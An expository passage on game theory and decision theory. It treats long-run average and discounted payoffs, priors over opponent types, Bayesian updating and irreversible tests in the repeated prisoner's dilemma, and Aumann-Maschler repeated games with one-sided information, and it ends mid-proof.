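The best lower limit and the best upper limit of the average payoff are also equal in every one-player problem with finitely many states and actions. No strategy can average more than $v_T$ over $T$ stages, so the upper limit of its average payoff is at most the limit of $v_T$. The average payoff under Blackwell's stationary strategy converges to that limit.

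With infinitely many actions, there may be no stationary strategy that is close to optimal. According to Bishop and colleagues, Feinberg proved in 1980 that the optimal values for the lower and upper limits of the average payoff still agree whenever the number of states is finite. They can differ when there are infinitely many states, as in the earlier chain whose payoffs follow the doubling runs. The player cannot affect those payoffs, so the best lower limit is 1/3 and the best upper limit is 2/3.

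### Discounting from the first stage

Discounting gives every bounded payoff stream a utility for each discount rate λ. But a patient player's utility should converge as λ goes to 0, and it does not for the doubling runs.

Write $D_\lambda$ for the discounted payoff of a stream. For bounded payoffs,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}U_T\;\le\;\liminf_{\lambda\to0}D_\lambda\;\le\;\limsup_{\lambda\to0}D_\lambda\;\le\;\limsup_{T\to\infty}U_T .$$

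These inequalities hold because $D_\lambda$ is a weighted average of the $U_T$ that puts more and more weight on long horizons. A theorem of Hardy and Littlewood shows that if payoffs are bounded and $D_\lambda$ converges, then $U_T$ converges to the same limit. The inequalities alone do not imply this, since they allow $U_T$ to oscillate while $D_\lambda$ converges.

One proof approximates a finite-horizon average by combining discounted averages. For small λ, the weight on stage t is roughly proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$. Discount rates of 2λ, 3λ and so on give roughly the square, the cube and higher powers of this curve. A suitable combination of these curves comes as close as desired to equal weight on the first 1/λ stages and none afterwards. If $D_\lambda$ converges as λ tends to 0, the payoff under every such combination converges too. Because payoffs are bounded, the small mismatch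 in the weights can change the result only slightly, so the average over the first 1/λ stages also converges.

For the doubling runs, Keating and Reade (2000), in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*, calculated how $D_\lambda$ behaves. With x = 1 − λ, it equals

$$D_\lambda=\frac{x-x^2+x^4-x^8+x^{16}-\cdots}{x}.$$

As λ goes to 0, $D_\lambda$ oscillates around 1/2 with an amplitude of only 0.00275, completing one cycle each time λ shrinks by a factor of four. Smooth discounting spreads the weight over several runs, which nearly cancel. Anyone who computed $D_\lambda$ to two decimal places would see 0.50 for every small λ and might conclude that the long-run average exists, although $U_T$ keeps oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3.

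Discounting does not always dampen the swings this much. Bishop and colleagues show that $D_\lambda$ also swings between 0 and 1 for the factorial runs. In another of their examples, the payoff is 0 from stage k! through stage 2·k! − 1, for every k, and 1 otherwise. The average then has lower limit 1/2 and the discounted payoff has lower limit 3/4, while both have upper limit 1.

### The discounted value of the future

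Hutter studies a different quantity, in which the discount weights stay fixed and the starting point moves. Let $\gamma_i$ be the weight on stage i and $\Gamma_k$ the total weight from stage k onwards. The discounted value of the future at stage k is

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i g_i .$$

Hutter asks a separate question, whether $V_k$ converges as k grows. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average tends to 1/2, and so does the discounted payoff from the first stage as λ goes to 0. But with λ fixed at 0.1, $V_k$ does not converge. It alternates between about 0.526 when the next payoff is 1 and about 0.474 when the next payoff is 0.

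Whether $V_k$ and $U_T$ converge together depends on how far ahead the weights reach. Hutter measures this by the quasi-horizon, $h_k=\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$. His theorems assume that the weights never increase from one stage to the next. If $h_k$ grows at least in proportion to $k$, convergence of the average $U_T$ implies convergence of $V_k$. If $h_k$ grows at most in proportion to $k$, convergence of $V_k$ implies convergence of $U_T$. Neither condition can be weakened, because whenever one fails, Hutter constructs a stream for which the corresponding implication also fails.

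| Weight on stage k | Quasi-horizon | If $U_T$ converges, must $V_k$? | If $V_k$ converges, must $U_T$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1-\lambda)^k$ | 1/λ, constant | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k | yes | no |

The sequence of runs 1, 00, 111, 0000, ... illustrates the first two rows, and its average converges to 1/2. With the constant horizon in the first row, $V_k$ keeps swinging between values close to 0 and 1, because late runs are much longer than the horizon and the current run eventually carries almost all the weight. With the quadratic weights in the second row, the horizon covers more and more runs and $V_k$ tends to 1/2.

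The doubling runs illustrate the last row. Under those weights, the total weight of the j-th run is roughly proportional to $1/j^2$, so neighbouring late runs have almost equal weight. $V_k$ therefore converges to 1/2 even though the average never settles.

Hutter also proves that, for every stream of bounded payoffs and all weights that never increase, the two limits are equal if both exist. Without the condition on the weights, the limits can differ. If only the even stages carry weight, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has $V_k=0$ for every k, while its average tends to 1/2.

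Hutter recommends the quadratic weights because they make an agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age and require no choice of time scale. But they do not enlarge the set of streams that have a long-run utility, because with these weights $V_k$ converges exactly when $U_T$ does.

### Averaging before or after taking the limit

So far the player has followed a fixed sequence. With randomness, the average $A_T$ along a single play can oscillate while its expectation, $U_T$, converges, as in the earlier example of a fair coin that chooses between the doubling runs and the exchanged stream. In general, for bounded payoffs,

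$$E\Big[\liminf_{T\to\infty}A_T\Big]\le\liminf_{T\to\infty}U_T\le\limsup_{T\to\infty}U_T\le E\Big[\limsup_{T\to\infty}A_T\Big].$$

In the coin example, the four numbers are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. The first inequality follows from Fatou's lemma. On each play, the smallest average from some horizon onwards is no larger than the average at any of those horizons. Taking expectations and then letting the starting horizon grow gives the inequality. The last inequality follows by the same argument with the signs reversed.

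The two orders suit different situations. The player expects 1/2 if someone fixes the end date before the coin toss, but someone who sees the toss first can choose an arbitrarily distant end date that holds the average close to 1/3. Taking the lower limit on each play protects against such a choice. A linear extension of the long-run average gives 1/2 in either order, because the utilities of the two streams add to 1.

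The gap between the expected long-run average and the expected lower limit of the average can be nearly as wide as the range of payoffs. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) describes a player who chooses a payoff of 0 or 1 by a random draw at stages 1, 3, 15, 255, 65,535 and so on, and keeps it until the next draw. Suppose each draw gives 0 with probability 0.01. The expected payoff is 0.99 at every stage, so $U_T=0.99$ for every T. But if the draw at stage 255 gives 0, the average falls to at most 254/65,534, or about 0.004, by stage 65,534. With probability 1 there are infinitely many blocks of 0s, and later ones bring the average even closer to 0. The expected lower limit is therefore 0.

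On average, the first 0 comes at the hundredth draw, which happens at a stage whose number has more than $10^{29}$ digits. So 0.99 is the more useful figure for any realistic horizon.

A player can avoid the gap by choosing a suitable strategy. Venel and Ziliotto proved that in one-player problems with finitely many states, actions and signals, even when the state is hidden, for any ε > 0 some strategy without randomisation has an expected lower limit within ε of the limit value. In their example, the player takes 1 at every stage. The order of averaging and taking limits can therefore change the utility of a given strategy, but not the best utility attainable in these problems.

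### A limit of good plans that is a bad plan

Even when every plan's payoff has a limit, the limit of the best finite-horizon plans can be a bad plan. Hutter's lazy agent can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if it acts in cycle k. As its lifespan grows, its best plan is to act later and later, for a reward that tends to 1, but the limit of these plans is to wait forever and earn nothing.

If a discount rate λ replaces the lifespan, the agent waits longer as λ shrinks, as in the stopping problem with infinitely many states, and in the limit it never acts. Under Hutter's quadratic weights, the agent does act, and it sticks to its plan because each cycle's weight is fixed. But it acts in cycle 2, where the weighted reward is largest, so it receives only 1/2.

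Comparing rewards directly makes it easy to find a plan that does well for every long lifespan. Acting in cycle 100 earns 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best possible reward for every lifespan of at least 100 cycles.

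## Two possible opponents and a prior: the weighted sum

A player often does not know what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose that chance draws the opponent's type θ once, before play, from a prior p. The player's long-run average payoff is then a weighted sum,

$$U(\sigma)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(\sigma\mid\theta),$$

where $U(\sigma\mid\theta)$ is the long-run average payoff when the type is θ. With finitely many types, this holds whenever the average converges for each type. It therefore holds whenever the player and every type of opponent have finite memory.

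Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced types to deal with an infinite regress of beliefs. If two firms do not know each other's costs, each firm's price depends on what it believes about the other's costs, what it thinks the other believes about its own costs, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this regress with a lottery before the game. The lottery fixes every player's type, each player learns only its own type, and all players know the lottery's probabilities. The result is an ordinary game that begins with a chance move.

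*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) combines Harsanyi's types with Shapley's stochastic games. In the resulting stochastic Bayesian games, a type specifies both a player's payoffs and its strategy, so tit-for-tat and permanent defection count as two types of opponent.

With a single decision maker, the type becomes a fixed, unobserved feature of the environment. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) describes a family of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. The environment draws one process at the start, and the agent sees the states but not which process generates them. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) constructs a game in which an opponent secretly draws its type, and shows that this game is equivalent to such a family. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a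 Game a Markov Decision Process?*, accordingly treats Harsanyi's lottery and the unobserved index as one construction, in which the hidden type or index becomes part of the state.

### Deriving the sum

Fix the strategy profile σ. A player who knows the type may act differently for different types, but the rule that links its actions to the type must stay fixed too. Let $A_T$ be the average of a player's first T payoffs. By the law of total expectation, the expected average is the expected average for each type, weighted by the probability of that type:

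$$U_T(\sigma)=E_\sigma[A_T]=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,E_\sigma[A_T\mid\theta]=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U_T(\sigma\mid\theta).$$

This is exact at every horizon. With finitely many types, if each $U_T(\sigma\mid\theta)$ converges, then $U_T(\sigma)$ converges to the weighted sum of their limits. The converse fails in the earlier example of a coin toss between the doubling runs and the exchanged sequence, where $U_T$ converges although the average converges for neither type.

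If there are infinitely many types, the result also requires a common bound M on the absolute values of the payoffs. The proof splits the types in two, as Hutter does in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. For any small ε, some finite set of types has total prior weight at least 1 − ε. From some horizon on, the averages for these types are all within ε of their limits. The averages for the remaining types can be off by at most 2M, and those types have total weight at most ε, so the weighted sum of the averages is within (1 + 2M)ε of the weighted sum of the limits.

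Without a common bound, the formula can fail. Suppose type n has probability $2^{-n}$, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and yields a payoff of $2^n$ at stage n and 0 at every other stage. The long-run average is 0 for every type, so the weighted sum is 0. But the expected payoff at each stage n is $2^{-n}\cdot2^n=1$, so $U_T=1$ for every T.

Even with bounded payoffs, infinitely many types can slow convergence down. Suppose type n has probability 1/(n(n+1)) and yields 1 for the first n stages and 0 afterwards. For each type, the average is n/T once T exceeds n. Since the type is at least k with probability 1/k, the mixture has

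$$U_T=\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\right),$$

which still tends to 0, but only about as fast as (ln T)/T.

For a fixed σ, the sum is linear in the prior, so with two types its graph is a straight line. A single decision maker who picks the best strategy for each prior gets the maximum of these lines, which is a convex function of the prior. Hutter states the resulting inequality, that the best payoff under a mixture of environments is at most the weighted sum of the best payoffs in each. The difference is what the player loses by not knowing the type.

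### Before and after a player learns its type

When players have their own types, a player's utility also depends on when it is calculated. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, distinguish three stages. At the ex-ante stage, no player knows any type. At the interim stage, each player knows only its own type, and at the ex-post stage, everyone knows all the types. Harsanyi's notation likewise separates a player's unconditional expected payoff from its expected payoff given its own type.

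If $\theta_i$ is player i's own type and $\theta_{-i}$ the types of the others, the interim utility is

$$U_i(\sigma\mid\theta_i)=\sum_{\theta_{-i}}p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\sigma\mid\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),$$

and the ex-ante utility is the sum of $p(\theta_i)\,U_i(\sigma\mid\theta_i)$ over the player's own types. The interim weights are conditional probabilities because a player's own type can be evidence about the others.

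For example, suppose each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two tit-for-tat players average −1 each in the long run, and in every other pairing both players average −2. Both play tit-for-tat with probability 0.4, both always defect with probability 0.4, and each mixed pairing occurs with probability 0.1. A player who learns that it plays tit-for-tat assigns probability 0.8 to its opponent also playing tit-for-tat, so its interim utility is 0.8(−1) + 0.2(−2) = −1.2. A defector's interim utility is −2, and the ex-ante utility is −1.6. If the types were independent and equally likely, a tit-for-tat player's interim utility would be −1.5 and the ex-ante utility would be −1.75.

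When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player can plan equally well before or after learning its type. The ex-ante utility is a sum with one term for each of the player's own types, and the plan for one type does not affect the terms for the others. Choosing the best plan for each type therefore gives the best overall plan.

But the strategies may depend on the prior, and then the weighted sum is no longer linear in it. In a one-shot example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent responds without knowing whether the entrant is strong or weak. A strong entrant earns 3 if the incumbent accommodates it and 1 if the incumbent fights. A weak entrant earns 2 or −2, respectively, and either type earns 0 by staying out. The incumbent gets −1 from fighting a strong entrant, 2 from fighting a weak one and 1 from accommodating either. If the entrant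 is strong with probability 0.6, both types enter and the incumbent accommodates. The interim utilities are then 3 for the strong type and 2 for the weak type, and the ex-ante utility is 0.6·3 + 0.4·2 = 2.6.

As long as these strategies stay fixed, the entrant's ex-ante utility is 2 + μ, where μ is the probability that it is strong. When μ is below 1/3, the incumbent would prefer to fight if both types always entered, so in equilibrium the weak type enters only some of the time and the incumbent fights half the time. The strong type then gets 2 and the weak type gets 0, which makes the ex-ante utility 2μ. As μ falls past 1/3, the entrant's utility drops from about 7/3 to about 2/3.

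### Updating the weights during play

The prior is the right set of weights only before play. After a history h, the player's belief in type θ is, by Bayes' rule,

$$b_h(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\,P(h\mid\theta')},$$

and its utility from then on is the sum of $b_h(\theta)\,U(\sigma\mid\theta,h)$ over the types. The player's own choice probabilities cancel in this formula, because they cannot depend on a type the player does not know. Only the opponent's actions and the moves of the state carry information.

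Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, work out such an update for a card game. A deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player may sample cards before guessing which card has two copies. Suppose the player starts with a belief of 3/4 that card 2 has two copies. Seeing card 2 raises this belief to 6/7, and seeing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. These draws have probabilities 7/12 and 5/12, so the expected belief after the draw is (7/12)(6/7) + (5/12)(3/5) = 3/4, the same as before.

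Renault (2018) notes in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that whenever a Bayesian learns about a fixed unknown, today's belief equals the expected value of tomorrow's. If the long-run averages exist, the utility before play also equals the expected utility after any given number of stages, because the payoffs from those stages do not affect the long-run average. A player who later uses the updated weights is therefore following the plan that was best at the start. Keeping the original weights would mean still preparing for types that the evidence has ruled out.

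The rule assumes that the type never changes. Albrecht and colleagues also consider games that redraw types at every stage, and show how the rule can fail in them. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and chance picks between them at each stage. Once both actions have appeared, each type has probability 0 of producing the history, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

A player does not always need to identify the opponent's type. In another of their examples, if the player defects, the opponent switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. If the opponent switches, the player never becomes certain which type it faces, but both types now behave identically, so their weights no longer affect the player's utility.

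### An opponent that is free to test

The payoff a player can get under a prior depends on whether it can learn the opponent's type without losing much payoff. The next table gives the player's long-run average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma against four types of opponent. The punisher cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever.

| Player's strategy | Tit-for-tat | Always defects | Always cooperates | Punisher |
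|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Always defect | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Best reply to a known type | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

For any prior over the four types, a strategy's utility is the sum of the entries in its row, weighted by the prior. If all four types are equally likely, copying has utility −1.25, either constant strategy has utility −1.5, and a player who knew the type would get −1.

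Suppose first that the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. Copying gives the best possible long-run average against both types, so not knowing the type costs nothing in the limit. At a finite horizon it costs very little. Against tit-for-tat, both players cooperate at every stage. Against a defector, the opening cooperation earns −3 instead of −2, and every later stage earns −2. Hence

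$$U_T=-q-(1-q)\left(2+\frac1T\right)\longrightarrow -2+q.$$

The opponent's first action reveals its type, so the belief moves from q to 0 or 1 after one stage. With q = 1/2, the average over 100 stages is −1.505, and the limit is −1.5.

A clumsier test, defecting at the first stage, also leaves the player's long-run average against tit-for-tat unchanged if the player cooperates at every stage after that. The player earns 0 and −3 in the first two stages and −1 from then on, a total of 1 less than if it had cooperated from the start. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last action, so the defection has no permanent effect once the player cooperates. If the player instead copies the opponent after defecting, they fall into the alternating pattern described earlier and the player averages −1.5.

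*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports the same pattern for a learning agent. After a few exploratory moves, the gap between the average rate of cooperation and its optimum shrank at about 1/t, as expected when a fixed total loss is spread over t rounds. However, the agent had to plan nine moves ahead to learn to cooperate with an opponent who requires two cooperative moves in a row, and it still failed when the opponent required three.

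### A test that cannot be undone

Suppose the opponent is the punisher with probability p and otherwise always cooperates. Both types cooperate until the player defects, so the player's belief that the opponent is the punisher stays at p for as long as the player cooperates. A single defection reveals the type at the next stage. If the opponent always cooperates, the player can defect forever and earn 0 per stage. If the opponent is the punisher, the player can earn at most −2 per stage from then on.

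Defecting therefore has a long-run average payoff of −2p and cooperating has −1, so the player should defect if p is below 1/2. A player who knew the type would get 0 against the unconditional cooperator and −1 against the punisher, or −p on average. Not knowing the type therefore lowers the average payoff by p when p is below 1/2 and by 1 − p when it is above. The loss is largest at p = 1/2, where it averages half a point per stage.

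Waiting before the test does not help. If the player first defects at stage k of a T-stage game and then keeps defecting, its expected total is

$$-(k-1)-2p\,(T-k).$$

This sum changes by 2p − 1 with each stage of delay, so the player should defect at once if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, it should wait until the last stage, when no punishment can follow. With p = 0.3 and T = 100, the average payoff is −0.594 if the player defects from the first stage, −0.79 if it defects from stage 50, and −0.99 if it waits until the last stage.

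*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for learning agents, includes partners of this kind. One retaliates forever after a single defection and another after two. A player who knew it faced the more tolerant partner could defect once without punishment, but would gain only 1 in total and nothing in the long-run average. If the partner were the stricter one, the same defection would reduce the player's payoff by 1 per stage forever. *Melting Pot 2.0* advises cooperating with both.

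### When the cost of learning vanishes

In general, success against every type depends on whether some single strategy comes close to the best long-run average against all of them, and not just on whether an opponent forgives, as tit-for-tat does and the punisher does not. Hutter proves that if such a strategy exists, or even a separate one for each horizon, then maximising the weighted sum at each horizon also gives an average that approaches the best for every type. The prior needs only to give each type a positive probability.

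A large shortfall against one type would lower the weighted sum. Suppose some strategy's shortfalls from the best average payoff against each type, weighted by the prior, add up to Δ. For the strategy that maximises the weighted sum of payoffs, this total is at most Δ, so its shortfall against a type with prior probability w is at most Δ/w. With Δ = 0.001, this allows a shortfall of 0.002 against a type with probability 1/2, but 0.1 against a type with probability 0.01. Unlikely types can therefore take much longer to learn about.

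Hutter applies this to one-player problems in which some strategy keeps returning to every state. With a horizon of m stages, the player can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ stages, estimate the transition probabilities, and then use the best strategy for the estimates. The random phase takes up a share $m^{-1/3}$ of the horizon, and the estimates have errors of order $1/\sqrt{m^{2/3}}=m^{-1/3}$, so the total loss per stage is also of order $m^{-1/3}$. For a million stages, the random phase lasts about 10,000 stages, or 1% of the horizon. The argument fails against the punisher, because the player cannot get back to the situation before the first defection.

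These strategies depend on the horizon m, but *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) proves that every one-player problem with finitely many hidden states has a uniform value. The hidden state can include the opponent's type and memory. So if the game is finite and the prior covers finitely many finite-memory opponents, then for any small error, one strategy comes within that error of the best payoff at every sufficiently long horizon. This is true even when a test is irreversible, because the best payoff already reflects the risk of testing. In the punisher example, always defecting is such a strategy when p is below 1/2, and always cooperating is one when p is above 1/2.

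Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* how learning can fail without a fixed list of types. They call a partner flexible if, after any history, following a fixed plan for a bounded number of stages is enough to learn its long-run average payoff. Against flexible partners, known algorithms do as well in the long run as the best plan on a given list. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to always cooperating or always defecting, but the punisher is not.

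Fictitious play, where the partner responds to how often the player has used each action in the past, is not flexible either, although the player can eventually recover from any mistake. In one example, the player and partner earn 2 when their actions match and 0 when they do not. If the player uses one action for n stages and then changes to the other, the partner follows only after more than n further stages. By then the player's average has fallen from 2 to about 1. The later the player starts testing the other action, the more total payoff the test loses.

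Loftin and Oliehoek prove an impossibility result for partners who demand ever longer trials, even if each fixed action's long-run average is the same after any history. For every learning rule in a coordination game with N ≥ 3 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, they construct such a partner against whom the rule falls short of the best fixed action. They can make the shortfall exceed any number below ½((N − 2)/N)², which is 1/18 for three actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because they design the partner after the learning rule is known, and the partner need not come from a list fixed in advance.

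### A wrong prior, or none

In the first example, the player can copy the opponent without knowing the prior. When testing the opponent has irreversible effects, a wrong prior can permanently lower the player's payoff. If the true probability of the punisher is 0.8 but the player believes it is 0.3, the player defects and gets −1.6 instead of −1. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that prior beliefs can significantly affect long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

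Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, use matching pennies to measure the danger of relying on a prediction about the other player. In this game, a player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. A player who fully trusts its prediction of the other's coin gets the best payoff if the prediction is right, but can fall 2 short of it if the prediction is wrong. A player who ignores the prediction and tosses a fair coin can fall 1 short either way. Li and colleagues show that the two shortfalls cannot add up to less than 2, so a player who limits the shortfall from a wrong prediction to less than 2 must accept some shortfall when the prediction is right.

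Without a prior, the player can look for the best guarantee against every type, as *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) does for one-player problems. For goals that depend on which states keep recurring, Bordais and Raskin prove that this guarantee equals the minimum, over all priors, of the best prior-weighted sum of payoffs the player can achieve.

The same equality holds in a two-partner example from Loftin and Oliehoek. One partner gives the player 2 per stage as long as the player keeps choosing action 1, and the other does the same for action 2. The first wrong choice reduces the payoff to 1 forever. If the first partner has probability p, starting with action 1 is worth 1 + p and starting with action 2 is worth 2 − p. The larger of these values is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 3/2. Without a prior, the player can guarantee exactly 3/2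 by tossing a fair coin at the start and sticking with the chosen action.

### Where the weighted sum fails

Because lower limits are not additive, the decomposition can fail if a player uses them when the average does not converge.

Suppose one type yields the doubling runs and the other the exchanged sequence, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. If $A_T$ is the average for the first type, the average for the second is $1-A_T$, and the mixture has

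$$U_T=\tfrac34A_T+\tfrac14(1-A_T)=\tfrac14+\tfrac12A_T.$$

Since $A_T$ swings between 1/3 and about 2/3, the mixture has lower limit 5/12 and upper limit 7/12. But each type's average has lower limit 1/3, so the weighted sum of the lower limits is only 1/3. The mixture's lower limit is higher because when one type's average is near 1/3, the other's is near 2/3.

In general, for bounded payoffs,

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\liminf_{T\to\infty}U_T(\sigma\mid\theta)\;\le\;\liminf_{T\to\infty}U_T(\sigma)\;\le\;\limsup_{T\to\infty}U_T(\sigma)\;\le\;\sum_\theta p(\theta)\limsup_{T\to\infty}U_T(\sigma\mid\theta).$$

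With finitely many types, every type's average eventually stays above its lower limit minus any given positive margin, so the weighted sum of the averages eventually stays above the weighted sum of the lower limits minus the same margin. This proves the first inequality, and the same argument with upper limits proves the last. With infinitely many types, both inequalities follow from Fatou's lemma. If the average converges for all types but one, the first and last inequalities become equalities, because only one term can still oscillate.

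This failure can make a player's choice depend on whether it has learned its own type. Suppose each of the player's two possible types receives one of the two sequences, and the player can exchange its sequence for a constant payoff of 0.4. A player that evaluates sequences by their lower limits keeps its sequence before learning its type, because 5/12 is more than 0.4. After learning its type, it prefers the constant payoff whichever type it has, because 1/3 is less than 0.4. With upper limits, the reversal can go the other way. The player would accept a constant 0.6 before learning its type, because the mixture is worth only 7/12, but reject it afterwards, because either sequence is worth 2/3.

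Banach limits avoid this problem because they are linear. The identity for $U_T$ holds at every horizon, so applying the same Banach limit to both sides gives the weighted sum, whether or not the averages converge. If the doubling runs have utility c, the mixture has utility (3/4)c + (1/4)(1 − c) = 1/4 + c/2, which ranges from 5/12 to 7/12 as c ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. The argument extends to a countably infinite set of types with bounded payoffs, because the types outside a large enough finite set can together change the average at any horizon by only a small amount.

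## One player knows the type: the value bends with the prior

A player's utility is linear in the prior when strategies are fixed, but the value of the game can be curved because the players choose their strategies based on the prior. In a zero-sum game where only one player knows the type, $v_T$ is a concave function of the prior. Its limit depends on how much the informed player can use its information without revealing it.

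Aumann and Maschler introduced these games in the 1960s, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The type is a with probability p and b otherwise, and only the informed player learns it. The type determines which payoff matrix, $G^a$ or $G^b$, the players use at every stage. The informed player chooses a row, the uninformed player chooses a column, and the uninformed player pays the informed player the corresponding entry. Both see all past actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the type.

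### Why the value is concave

Fix a strategy τ for the uninformed player. The informed player can choose its best reply to τ separately for each type. If these replies earn averages of $A_T(\tau)$ for type a and $B_T(\tau)$ for type b, the expected average is a straight line in p. The uninformed player then chooses the strategy with the lowest line at the given prior, so

$$v_T(p)=\min_\tau\big[p\,A_T(\tau)+(1-p)\,B_T(\tau)\big].$$

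A minimum of straight lines is concave. (The single decision maker who did not know the type took a maximum of lines, which is convex.)

Consider the following matrices, called the corner game below:

$$G^a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a single stage, the informed player should play Top if the type is a and Bottom if it is b. This earns p against Left and 1 − p against Right. Any mix of the columns earns an amount between these two, so $v_1(p)=\min(p,1-p)$, which is 1/2 at p = 1/2. If the uninformed player also knew the type, they would choose the column of zeros, so the value would be 0 for either type and the weighted sum of the two values would be 0 for every prior. By concavity, $v_T$ is never below this weighted sum, and the difference is what the informed player gains from the other's ignorance.

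### Ignoring the type, or revealing part of it

In a longer game, playing Top for type a and Bottom for type b works only once, because the first action reveals the type and the uninformed player can then choose the column of zeros from then on. At p = 1/2, this strategy guarantees the informed player a total of only 1/2, or an average of 1/(2T) over T stages.

The informed player could instead ignore the type. Both players then face the average matrix $pG^a+(1-p)G^b$ at every stage. Let u(p) be the value of this matrix. In the corner game, the average matrix has p and 1 − p on its diagonal. Playing Top with probability 1 − p guarantees p(1 − p) against either column, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

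Between these extremes, the informed player can reveal part of its information. Suppose it wants to move the uninformed player's belief from p to p′ with probability μ and to p″ otherwise, where p = μp′ + (1 − μ)p″. It can send a signal with probability μp′/p if the type is a, and μ(1 − p′)/(1 − p) if the type is b. By Bayes' rule, the signal moves the belief to p′ and its absence moves the belief to p″. Renault calls the general version of this construction the splitting lemma.

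After the split, the informed player uses the best mix of rows for the new average matrix at every stage and does not use the type again. This guarantees μu(p′) + (1 − μ)u(p″) at every horizon. The best split gives the concave envelope of u, written cav u, the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere, so $v_T(p)\ge\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ for every T.

Aumann and Maschler proved that $v_T(p)$ converges to cav u(p), and that cav u(p) is also the uniform value.

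### Three games

In the corner game, u is concave, so cav u = u and the informed player should reveal nothing in the long run. At p = 1/2, the limit value is 1/4.

Short games are worth more than long ones. Renault gives a formula that computes each value from the previous one, in which the informed player maximises the payoff of the first stage plus the value of the remaining stages at the new belief. For two stages and p = 1/2, by symmetry, it is enough to consider strategies where the informed player starts with Top for type a and Bottom for type b, each with probability α ≥ 1/2. The first stage is then worth α/2. After seeing the action, the uninformed player assigns probability α to the type it suggests, so the last stage is worth 1 − α. The total, 1 − α/2, is largest at α = 1/2, where the action reveals nothing about the type. The informed player therefore hides the type in the first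 stage and uses it in the last, for a total of 3/4 and an average of $v_2=3/8$. The same calculation gives $v_3=1/3$.

Replacing each 1 with −1 gives the penalty game. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex, and cav u(p) = 0. The informed player avoids every loss by playing Bottom for type a and Top for type b. This reveals the type at once, but the uninformed player cannot profit from it, so $v_T=0$ for every T.

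Partial revelation is best in a third game, which has three columns:

$$G^a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^b=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average matrix has rows (4p, 4 − 4p, 4p − 2) and (4p, 4 − 4p, 2 − 4p). Only the right column depends on the row, so

$$u(p)=\min\{4p,\;4-4p,\;|4p-2|\}.$$

This function rises to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 again at p = 3/4 and falls back to 0. Its concave envelope equals 1 between the peaks.

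At p = 1/2, an informed player who ignores the type earns 0, because the uninformed player chooses the right column. Revealing the type also earns 0, since the uninformed player chooses the middle column against type a and the left column against type b. The best strategy is to pick one row at the start and repeat it forever, choosing Top with probability 3/4 for type a and 1/4 for type b. After Top, the belief in type a is 3/4, and the left, middle and right columns give the informed player expected payoffs of 3, 1 and 1. After Bottom, the belief is 1/4 and the expected payoffs are 1, 3 and 1. The informed player therefore earns at least 1 in expectation at every stage.

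| Long-run payoff guaranteed at p = 1/2 | Ignore the type | Reveal the type | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Penalty game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the informed player cannot do better

The splitting argument shows that $v_T$ is at least cav u. To prove that the limit is no higher, it is enough to find a good reply to each strategy of the informed player, so we can assume the uninformed player knows that strategy. Let $p_t$ be the uninformed player's resulting belief in type a after t stages, with $p_0=p$. At each stage, the uninformed player uses the best mix of columns for the average matrix at its current belief.

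The proof that Renault gives rests on a limit to how much beliefs can move. The expected value of the next belief equals the current belief, so

$$E\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]=E[p_{t+1}^2]-E[p_t^2].$$

Summed over T stages, the right-hand side is $E[p_T^2]-p^2$, which is at most p(1 − p). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

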